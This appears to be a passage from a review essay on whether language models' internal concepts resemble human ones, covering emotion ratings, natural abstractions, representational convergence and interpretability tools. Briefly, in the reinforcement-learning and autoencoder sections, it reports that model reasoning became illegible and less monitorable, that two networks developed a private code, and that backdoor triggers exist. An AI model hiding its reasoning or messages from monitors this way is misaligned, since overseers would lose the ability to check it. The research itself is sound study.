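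Unlike the compression score, this comparison calculates human distances from human ratings and each model's distances from that model's ratings. But the human rating for each scenario is an average over fewer than four people, and different people rated different scenarios. Disagreements between people therefore make the emotions look less distinct in the human data, while each model's ratings come from a single system. The study reports that the difference remains after controls for noise in the human data. But each person rated only about two scenarios per emotion, which is too few to show how sharply any one person separates guilt from shame.

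Leaving the emotion's name out of the prompt weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Asking the models to answer as people of different nationalities changed almost nothing. Giving them extreme personalities made their ratings more varied, but the personalities that increased variation the most also moved the ratings further from human ones.

The study also traces the effect through the training of OLMo-3-7B. After the first stage of text prediction, OLMo separated the emotions less than people did. The separation grew most during midtraining, a later stage with more reasoning text, and post-training hardly changed it. Sharp boundaries between emotions may therefore not come directly from predicting ordinary web text. However, a model at the first stage may not yet understand the task and so give everything similar ratings, which would also make the separation small.

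Studies of emotion also disagree. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that models and people gave closely matching ratings of how pleasant or exciting words are. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) found some of the largest differences between models and people in emotion, socialness and whether something is alive. They had people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate Mandarin words from spoken stories, then tested how well the ratings explained the match between a storyteller's brain activity and the listeners'. Models' average ratings of single words can agree well with people's even if the models miss differences that matter for following a story.

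### What brings models closer to people

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, looked for the design choices that matter most for matching human concepts. They asked 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion weights, which of two objects was more like a third. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map of the objects and compared it with a map built from the judgments of 12,340 people. Models post-trained to follow instructions matched people best, as did models with larger attention heads (more numbers per head). The number of weights made little difference.

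Taken together, the studies don't agree on which choices help:

| Factor | Closer match with people | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Ratings of abstract words (Chlapanis and colleagues), ratings and brain activity in Mandarin (Hong and colleagues), categories in languages other than English (Shani and colleagues) | Lists of properties (Chlapanis and colleagues), object similarity (Studdiford and colleagues), categories in English (Shani and colleagues) |
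| Post-training | Object similarity (Studdiford and colleagues) | Boundaries between emotions (*Too Categorical to be Human*) |
| Training with images | Ratings related to vision (Xu, Peng and colleagues) | Object similarity (Studdiford and colleagues) |
| Reading text in both directions | Categories and typicality (Shani and colleagues) | |

Some of these conflicts may come from the tasks. Shani and colleagues found an effect of model size in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian but not in English. Their explanation is that even a small model is trained on enough English to classify a robin as a bird, so a larger one has little to gain there but may gain a lot in Russian. Fedzechkina and colleagues found a similar levelling off. Their correlation rose from 0.70 for the model with 70 million weights to 0.77 for the one with 1 billion, but only to 0.79 for the one with 12 billion.

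The benefit of instruction training may come partly from how similarity was measured. Studdiford and colleagues asked the models questions, and a model without instruction training may answer badly because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question, even if its concepts are the same as the trained version's. Comparing the two models' internal vectors would help show whether their concepts differ.

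The advantage for models that read in both directions is also hard to attribute. Shani and colleagues found it even among models they matched for training data. But models that read in both directions pass information from later words to earlier ones, while a next-token model has to prepare its prediction of the next token at every position. The advantage could therefore reflect where each network stores a word's meaning rather than whether the network represents that meaning at all.

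### What the researchers measure, and in whom

Most of the disagreement between the studies comes from measuring different things. An input vector holds information about a token before the model processes any context. A vector from a middle layer can hold a richer concept, but it is mixed with other information the network is processing. Answers to questions depend on what the model retrieves and how it interprets the request. This is why Llama-3-70B's concepts can look unlike people's in one study and much like them in another. Similarly, some models rate the similarity of numbers partly by their digits but still choose the closer value when a task requires it.

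Matching human ratings doesn't always show that a model's own concepts are structured like human ones. Training text contains many statements about what people find typical or pleasant, and may include the published ratings themselves. A model could learn to report that people consider robins typical birds without using typicality when it predicts ordinary sentences. Interventions on the model could test this, but most comparisons are only correlational.

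Human judgments vary too. When people pick the odd one out of three objects, they disagree enough that a model can't match their choices much more than 68% of the time, however human its concepts are. On emotions, people differ from one another in consistent ways, so a model that perfectly matches the average over many people may not match any one of them.

How closely a model's colour concepts match human ones can depend on which people it is compared with. Llama-3-70B does worst where similarity depends on colour. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare this with evidence that people blind from birth know about colours mostly by inference and differ markedly from sighted people. Xu, Peng and colleagues, however, cite other studies in which blind people's understanding of colour words closely resembled that of sighted people. On either account, a person who has never seen red can have a concept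 of red. If a model's colour judgments differ from those of sighted people, this is evidence that it organises colours differently from them, but other people may still organise colours as the model does.

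## What happens when the training signal is not human text

A close match between a model's concepts and people's doesn't show what caused it. The model may have learned its categories from language, whose vocabulary reflects abstractions that people found useful. Or the world may favour certain categories so strongly that people and models arrive at them independently. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on which categories an advanced AI system would use, distinguishes these two explanations.

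If language forces models to adopt human concepts, a network trained on something else should develop different concepts, but if the structure of the world forces them to, it should develop the same ones. The answer could also vary by concept, since a network trained only on video might have a category for dogs but not for Tuesdays.

### Information that survives a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed the best-known case for the world's structure, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he divided it into three claims:

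- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

One of Wentworth's examples is a turning gear. Its vast number of atoms all jostle, but one number describes how fast it turns. Suppose the atoms in a patch 2 cm from the axis move at an average of 10 cm per second. Dividing speed by distance gives 5 radians per second. A patch 4 cm from the axis moves at 20 cm per second, which also gives 5. Any patch is therefore enough to calculate the gear's rotation speed, but the jostling of one atom is almost useless for predicting the jostling of atoms on the other side.

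Write X and Y for the detailed states of two distant parts of a system, and S for the summary. The hypothesis is that

P(X, Y | S) = P(X | S) × P(Y | S)

Once S is known, further details of X don't help to predict Y.

*The Telephone Theorem*, a later post by Wentworth, explains why the other details disappear by comparing the world to the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no", and each person flips what they heard 10% of the time. After n people, the chance that the message is right is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is 90% after one person, 55% after ten and 50.6% after twenty, barely better than guessing. Only information that every step preserves perfectly can last indefinitely.

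A learner that has limited capacity and must predict distant events should therefore track the gear's speed and ignore the atoms. *Natural Latents* (2025) makes part of this argument precise. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one agent to guarantee that its hidden variable can be expressed in terms of another agent's. The guarantee holds only if the other agent's variable belongs to a particular broad class.

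The hypothesis is about the physical world, but the same reasoning applies to a document. Almost any full paragraph of a wrapped email reveals the line width, so the width is as redundant as the gear's speed. By this standard, the width is as natural to track as the email's topic. The number of characters in the current line is different, because it stops mattering soon after the next line break. So even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't imply that a network trained on text will track only what people talk about.

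### Where the theory falls short

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan agree that most possible ways of summarising the world are useless and that no reasonable learner would adopt them. They doubt that the theorems show much more than this.

The theorems leave a gap because they concern information, not how a system encodes it. A representation can contain information that is practically impossible to extract, as the hashes do in Yudkowsky's example. Two networks could therefore have all the same information about gears without sharing a concept in any useful sense.

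The theory also depends on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always near each other, either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If the variables are the two positions, one can infer something about each from the other, so they contain redundant information. But physicists could just as validly describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. These two variables may be independent, in which case there is no redundancy. Jenner and colleagues know of no good theory for choosing the right variables.

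Distance causes a similar problem, because the theorems describe what survives in the limit of infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, and most everyday concepts are useful only over some middle range. The theorems also don't separate one concept from another. If the speed and temperature of a gear are both redundant, so is three times the speed plus twice the temperature, though nobody would call that mixture a concept.

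As of 2023, no one had proved that different learners converge, and no major experiment had tested the hypothesis directly. The theory therefore makes convergence plausible but gives little evidence for it.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that convergence may depend on the kind of concept. There may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts are less stable. People have replaced most of ancient Greek physics but kept the Greeks' concept of a dog, so a learner that modelled the world better than people do might replace today's physics too. In that case, learning the world's structure would lead a model away from human concepts.

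### Comparing pictures with captions

Researchers have mostly tested convergence by comparing networks trained on different data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and objectives. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things; in the analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world.

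To test this, the researchers used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same with each caption. The researchers then compared neighbours. For a photograph of a lighthouse, they would list the pictures closest to it according to the vision model, and the captions closest to its caption according to the language model. With lists of ten, the score is

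alignment = average of (number of items on both lists) / 10

Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours matched. This is still well above chance, since unrelated vectors would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) with 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

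Some of the gap exists because captions leave out information. Alignment rose when the researchers used more detailed captions. Alignment was also higher for CLIP, a family of vision models that learn from pictures and captions together, but it fell after further training to sort pictures into fixed categories.

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn to make the similarity of two things reflect how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

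similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If lighthouses and the sea each appear in 1% of scenes, and appear together in 0.5%, they co-occur 50 times as often as they would by chance. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, this number would be the same for pictures and text, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

Images and captions each contain information the other lacks. Huh and colleagues note that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Nothing in a photograph corresponds to the line breaks in its caption. The argument therefore supports convergence only on what the two kinds of data share, which excludes most bookkeeping features.

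*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data have aligned structure, but objects on philosophical grounds that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This is a fair criticism of how Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence, but the measured alignment doesn't depend on that description.

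### Features that separate networks share

Convergence also occurs between networks of the same kind. Huh and colleagues review experiments with model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map. If the combined network works well, the two must represent their inputs in compatible ways. Stitching worked for vision models trained on different sets of pictures. Researchers also connected a vision model to a language model with only a single linear map, and the pair could answer questions about pictures. Other researchers found "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in different vision models.

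Networks don't always learn the same features. Jenner and colleagues cite an early study in which some features appeared in one vision network but not in others. They also cite a more recent one in which small networks learning a task from abstract algebra developed different representations, even though they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. Together with Shai and colleagues' hand-built transformer, these studies count against the strong version of the claim that training forces particular features, but not against the weak one.

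### Near neighbours after recalibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later found that part of the apparent convergence came from two problems with how researchers measured it, both of which get worse as models grow.

One source of error is width, the number of entries in each vector. On a limited set of examples, many similarity measures give unrelated vectors a positive score, which rises with the number of entries. The other source of error is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more opportunities for a high score by chance.

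Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that the lighthouse might go with a description of a goat. They recalculated the score after each shuffle, including the step that picks the best pair of layers. This gave a threshold τ that mismatched captions would exceed only 5% of the time. For measures with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

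or zero if the observed score is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 shrinks to 0.08, while a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. The score that looked higher was mostly chance.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 pictures paired with text, and checked how strongly each measure still rose with the language model's ability.

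| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall structure | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall structure | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

As models improve, they increasingly place the same items near each other, but there is little evidence that their overall structures converge. Even the distances between neighbours differ. Two models might both place a lighthouse near a harbour and a beach, but at different distances. Video models gave a similar result. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that shared an overall structure would also place the same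 items near each other.

This matters for the structure claim because many studies that compare models with people also rely on overall patterns of distances. A model that agrees with people about which concepts are neighbours will put robins with other birds, but its distance between guilt and shame may still differ from theirs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that measured similarity depends on the data used for the comparison as well as the models, and that researchers still disagree about what models converge to.

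Pierucci and colleagues add that convergence doesn't make a feature a human concept. Two networks could learn the same distinction without any person being able to describe it. The base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues matched across two transformers are a mild example, since few people would have thought to look for them.

### Data with less human selection

Training on pictures instead of text removes less human influence than it seems to. A photographer points the camera at a lighthouse rather than the gravel beside it, and usually puts the lighthouse near the middle of the frame. An editor then chooses which photograph to publish. Even without captions, the set of pictures therefore reflects which things people consider worth noticing. Adding captions weakens the test further because, as a commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* observes, predicting an English caption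 essentially requires the network to understand the picture in terms of English abstractions.

The same problem affects a striking result about colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in pictures, and colour words by how often they occur together in text. Both layouts were close to the one people perceive. But digital cameras record colour in three channels designed to suit human eyes, so the pictures aren't independent of human vision. Huh and colleagues also warn that many developers set out to build human-like systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

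Animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on people selecting the training data. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, according to a survey that Jenner and colleagues quote, and vision networks learn similar filters. Very different learners evidently develop edge detectors because of what the visual world is like. But edges are very different from concepts such as justice or Tuesday. The survey also found that only some species have these neurons arranged in pinwheel patterns.

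AlphaZero is a better test for abstract concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself and saw no human games. Researchers have found human chess concepts in it, along with the new ones that Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters. The human concepts support the containment claim within chess, while the new ones count against completeness on the narrower readings. But people invented chess, and a category such as "pawn" is useful only to a player who already has the rules.

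Some evidence also suggests that language contributes to human concepts. Lupyan and colleagues cite a study in which language input greatly improved the match between people's visual representations and those of networks trained on images. They also describe deaf children who grew up without a conventional sign language and struggled with tasks about other people's thoughts and about space. These children missed conversation as well as vocabulary, so we can't tell how much of their difficulty came from lacking words. Still, both findings suggest that some human concepts are harder than others to learn from the world's structure alone.

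### What task rewards change

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Often nobody grades the reasoning the model writes before its answer, so that reasoning no longer has to look like anything a person would write.

The best-known example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way from a text-prediction model and described in its 2025 report on R1. Its written reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, the model's results became slightly worse. Also in 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in unusual ways that were often hard to interpret. In September 2026,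 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its written reasoning was a less reliable guide to what the model was doing.

Strange wording is weak evidence of strange concepts. If a model's features for meaning are largely shared across languages, it can switch from English to Chinese mid-thought without changing the thought. An odd use of "disclaim" could likewise stand for an ordinary concept, such as declining to answer. Researchers would have to find the features behind the words to know which concepts the model is using.

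There is a mathematical reason to expect reinforcement learning to work mostly with what a model can already do. Developers often combine the reward R with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible probability for an answer y is

p(new) ∝ p(original) × exp(R / β)

Suppose the original model answers correctly 1% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty weight β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them from 1:99 to 148:99, so the model now answers correctly about 60% of the time. An answer that had zero probability under the original model still has zero probability after training. Even without the penalty, a model can learn only from answers it samples during training.

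This formula describes outputs, and a network could still build new features to produce the new probabilities. Experimental results are mixed. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models with this training solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many. *ProRL* (2025) reports that models trained for longer solved some problems that the original model never solved, however often it tried.

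In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found activation directions for reasoning steps such as checking a result, and added them to a text-prediction model at the points where a reasoning model would take those steps. This closed up to 91% of the gap between the two models on maths problems, without changing the weights. The result is good evidence that many of the mechanisms needed for reasoning existed before the extra training, and it fits with the early appearance of persona vectors and the presence of emotion structure before post-training. But the method looks for steps that the original model can already carry out, so a wholly new feature could account for part of the remaining gap.

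These models had already learned from trillions of tokens of text before this training, so the results don't cleanly test where concepts come from. If the models keep human concepts when trained on task rewards, the earlier text may be the reason.

### The missing comparison

The most direct way to answer the question would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, as Lupyan and colleagues suggest. They predict that networks trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies, understanding what others think, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. Transformers can learn from very different kinds of data, so their architecture does not prevent such a comparison.

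A fair comparison needs two networks of the same size and with the same amount of training, one trained on language and the other on recordings that nobody aimed, cropped or labelled. Robots could collect such recordings, but Huh and colleagues note that robot hardware is expensive and slow, which limits the amount and variety of data. A robot in a city would also record doors, chairs and road signs, which people built to fit their own categories. A robot in a forest would avoid most of these, but it would record nothing about money or promises. If a network trained on the forest recordings had no concept of a promise, that could be because the data contained too little about promises, not because the concept requires language.

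Researchers would also need to compare the two networks without reintroducing human categories. Captions and probe labels both reintroduce them. Researchers could instead record the same events in two forms, such as video and motion-sensor readings, and compare neighbours as Gröger and colleagues did. However, it is unclear how to add language to such a pair without a person deciding what to describe.

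A simulated world would avoid some of these difficulties. In 2021, Wentworth proposed training networks on simulations whose useful summaries researchers already know. One could extend this by describing the same simulation in two invented languages that divide it up differently, then training one network on each language and a third on the raw simulation. If all three networks used the same categories, the simulated world would explain them, but if the two language-trained networks each followed their own language's categories, the explanation would be the language. The result would be easy to interpret, but it would apply only to a world far simpler than the one people write about.

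## Whether a feature without a name is a non-human concept

Suppose researchers ran such a comparison and found a feature that nobody could name. It could be any of four things:

- a concept with a word that nobody has matched to the feature yet
- a concept without a word that a sentence can explain
- a feature whose role researchers know but whose content they can't describe
- an artefact of the method that found it

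### Features with and without words

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", it uses a concept that has a word, "spider", though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study, reports a direction for "spider" in the model's middle layers. When researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", Claude answered "6".

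An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a concept that no single word names. The model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied this with a tool that describes activations in English. In one conversation, well before the user mentioned vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for someone whose first language was "really" Russian. The model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

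The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language. To predict those answers, a model had to guess the original language from an English text. English has no word for a person who writes in English but should get an answer in Russian, or for the blend of value and digits in models' judgments of numbers, but both ideas are easy to explain.

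The context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B are known to mark one of two topics in a passage, but they have no fixed content that a label could describe.

### Labels from a network that has learned nothing

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no concepts of any kind. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on such transformers still yield latents with plausible labels. The automatic scores researchers use to judge labels didn't separate these transformers from trained ones.

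For example, an untrained network gives the token " cat" a random vector, but the vector is the same every time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. A language model shown texts where the latent is active will label it "mentions of cats". This label gets a high score because it predicts where the latent is active with few errors. But the label describes a pattern in the text, and the network has learned nothing about cats.

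When Bricken and colleagues shuffled a transformer's weights, the only readable latents they found were for single tokens. The two findings may be compatible, because a latent for one token can get as high an automatic score as a latent for an abstract idea.

A human-sounding label is therefore weak evidence for the containment claim. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on formal languages in which SAE latents matched understandable features of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. Intervening on a latent gives better evidence because it tests whether the latent affects that computation. An odd label is equally weak evidence against completeness, since the SAE may have produced the oddity, as it does with a latent for words that start with S, except "short".

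### Concepts outside human reach

Pierucci and colleagues want to find features that are none of these things. They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The remainder is

X = M \ H

and they call its members xeno-representations.

Whether Claude's character count belongs in X depends on what "adequately" means. It would belong if "adequately" required a single word, but Pierucci and colleagues set a stricter condition for membership. They keep unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts in H, because people can understand what a mermaid is by combining "human" and "fish". They also exclude from X scientific ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once someone explains them. Their claim that X has members therefore comes close to denying completeness even when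 "human concept" means anything a person could grasp.

One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that is active on deceptive promises, deceptive cadences in music, exceptions that change the meaning of a legal rule, and late branches that change a program's result. People would probably call this "a broken expectation", but the model might be tracking something more exact that this phrase only approximates.

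Another example is the point halfway between a model's vectors for love and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such a point always exists, because any two vectors have an average. Pierucci and colleagues agree that its existence means little unless the model uses it. Llama, for example, seems not to use the space between Monday and Tuesday.

They set three conditions for a candidate:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure again across a defined set of contexts.
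2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available ways of interpreting it give a weak or unstable description, although the structure itself is stable.

The first two conditions are good tests of whether a feature is real, and comparisons with random directions would help rule out artefacts. The last condition is less useful, because a feature can meet it just because researchers haven't found the right description yet. Claude's counting features could have met all three conditions while labels based on examples didn't yet describe what they did. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Meeting the conditions therefore makes a feature worth studying, but doesn't show that it lies outside H.

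A more demanding test would give people increasingly long explanations of the feature and check how well they could predict its activity in new texts. If their predictions stopped improving while still poor, and the feature reliably affected the model, the case for a non-human concept would be much stronger, though a better explanation might still exist.

Pierucci and colleagues outline a research programme and illustrate it with hypothetical features, but they don't demonstrate a xeno-representation. They call the existence of such representations an empirical question.

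### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

If models could organise information in so many ways, it is surprising that researchers mostly find concepts they already know. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the question, attributed to Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. They answer that researchers have mostly looked for human concepts, both when choosing what to probe for and when judging SAE latents by their labels.

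Bias in the search for features is a good reason not to treat the published findings as a complete account of what models represent. But it isn't evidence that models have non-human concepts, because a biased search would produce the same findings whether or not they did.

Searches without labels have found features that nobody was looking for, such as the latent for base64-encoded ASCII text and the features for character counts. Both were easy to explain. But this record is biased too, because researchers are more likely to write about features they understand. Sun and colleagues tried to classify all the dense latents in one model and explained fewer than half of them.

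### Counting properties

Pierucci and colleagues also argue from the number of possible properties. They count any set of internal states as a property, whether it contains the states in which the refusal direction exceeds some threshold or states picked at random. A network with N possible states therefore has 2ᴺ properties, because each state can be in or out of a set.

A toy network with 20 units that can each be on or off has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. If every set of states counts as a property, the network has 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ properties, a number with about 316,000 digits. An alphabet of 100 symbols gives only about 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of up to 1,000 characters, a number with 2,001 digits. So almost none of the properties has a description that short, even if every string describes one.

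If the number of states is infinite, some properties have no finite description at all. All finite descriptions, however long, can be put in a numbered list, but Cantor's theorem implies that no such list can include every set of states. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues say that for these networks the difference is only between short descriptions and very long ones.

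The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show what a model has learned. The calculation uses only the number of states, so it gives the same answer for an untrained network or a row of 20 light switches. It would also apply to the human brain, and nobody would conclude from it that people have concepts they can't grasp. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of the properties are arbitrary sets that no computation depends on.

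The argument is also weak because the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues are looking for have finite descriptions, unlike the properties that Cantor's theorem leaves without one. Researchers can describe any SAE latent by writing down a threshold and the few thousand numbers that make up its direction. Xeno-representations are likewise supposed to be features that researchers can locate with coordinates or an experimental procedure. Counting descriptions also doesn't show whether a person can understand a feature from its description.

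### What a model is ready to say

The researchers who swapped the spider for an ant were studying which parts of a model's activity it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. It measures how a small change to the vector at one layer affects the network's final vectors, at the same position and later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J(L) for each layer L, and the readout is

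softmax(U · norm(J(L) · h(L)))

where U is the output matrix and h(L) is the vector at that layer. Setting J(L) to leave the vector unchanged gives the ordinary logit lens. The method also yields a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point.

About 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of them. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations.

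The J-space affects Claude's answers more than its small share of the variance suggests. When the researchers split Claude's vectors for various concepts into two parts, the part in the J-space typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change its answer by swapping one concept for another. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the other part, scaled to the same size, did so 5% of the time.

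A model can represent a human concept, such as the length of a line, outside the J-space, so even if 90% of the activity is there, 90% of what the model represents isn't necessarily alien. In an experiment on line breaks, Claude continued a wrapped passage and broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. Results were similar across eleven passages.

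Claude therefore used line length in both tasks, but line length was in the J-space only when Claude had to report it. Similarly, Claude could predict an adjective without the word "adjective" in the readout, but the word appeared when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next. In both cases, Claude used a concept that people understand well without representing it in the J-space.

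Other evidence suggests that much of the remainder is familiar. The SAE features outside the J-space were mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the J-space isn't involved in speaking fluently, recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. However, SAE features can't account for everything in the activations, so they aren't a full inventory of the other 90%.

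Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can show only single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the lens may miss concepts that need a whole phrase. At some positions, the researchers couldn't make sense of the top words. They don't know whether these readouts are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they fail to recognise. They haven't studied the readouts systematically, so these are a reasonable place to look for non-human concepts but not yet evidence of them.

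### Translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, can write whole sentences. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

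FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The networks scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after initial training on summaries of the text, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after further training.

The second network can work out much more than the description says, because it is a copy of the model's own early and middle layers. If a description quotes a line of text, the second network could count the characters and include the count in its vector, even though the description never mentioned it. The result therefore does not show that English can express 60% to 80% of what is in the activations.

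*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a control that shows how large this effect can be. A network that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description scored 0.64. An NLA that read the activations at 12 positions scored about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Standard NLAs quote about 2.8 consecutive tokens, so copying can raise their scores less. Even so, a high score alone doesn't show that a description names the features it helps to rebuild.

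The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, an NLA's description might correctly give a text's topic as Korean history but name a source that the text never mentions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the reconstruction score can detect such errors. True descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they scored higher than fluent versions of themselves with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. A description can therefore be accurate enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what is in it.

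Descriptions can even work without being readable. In early experiments without the practice on summaries, some runs produced garbled text while their scores kept rising. The two networks had apparently developed a private code. The code could still have expressed human concepts, just as an ordinary word looks garbled when encoded in base64. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

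That leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of it may be detail that didn't fit into the description, and some would probably disappear with more training, because scores were still rising slowly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", so the model can't express it in language. They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even though researchers can detect it by other means.

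But a trigger can be as simple as a particular date, which anyone could understand, so something a model can't put into words may still be a human concept. An NLA is also poorly suited to finding non-human concepts because it has to answer in English. It might omit such a concept or describe it with the nearest familiar phrase, and a reader couldn't tell from the description that anything was missing.
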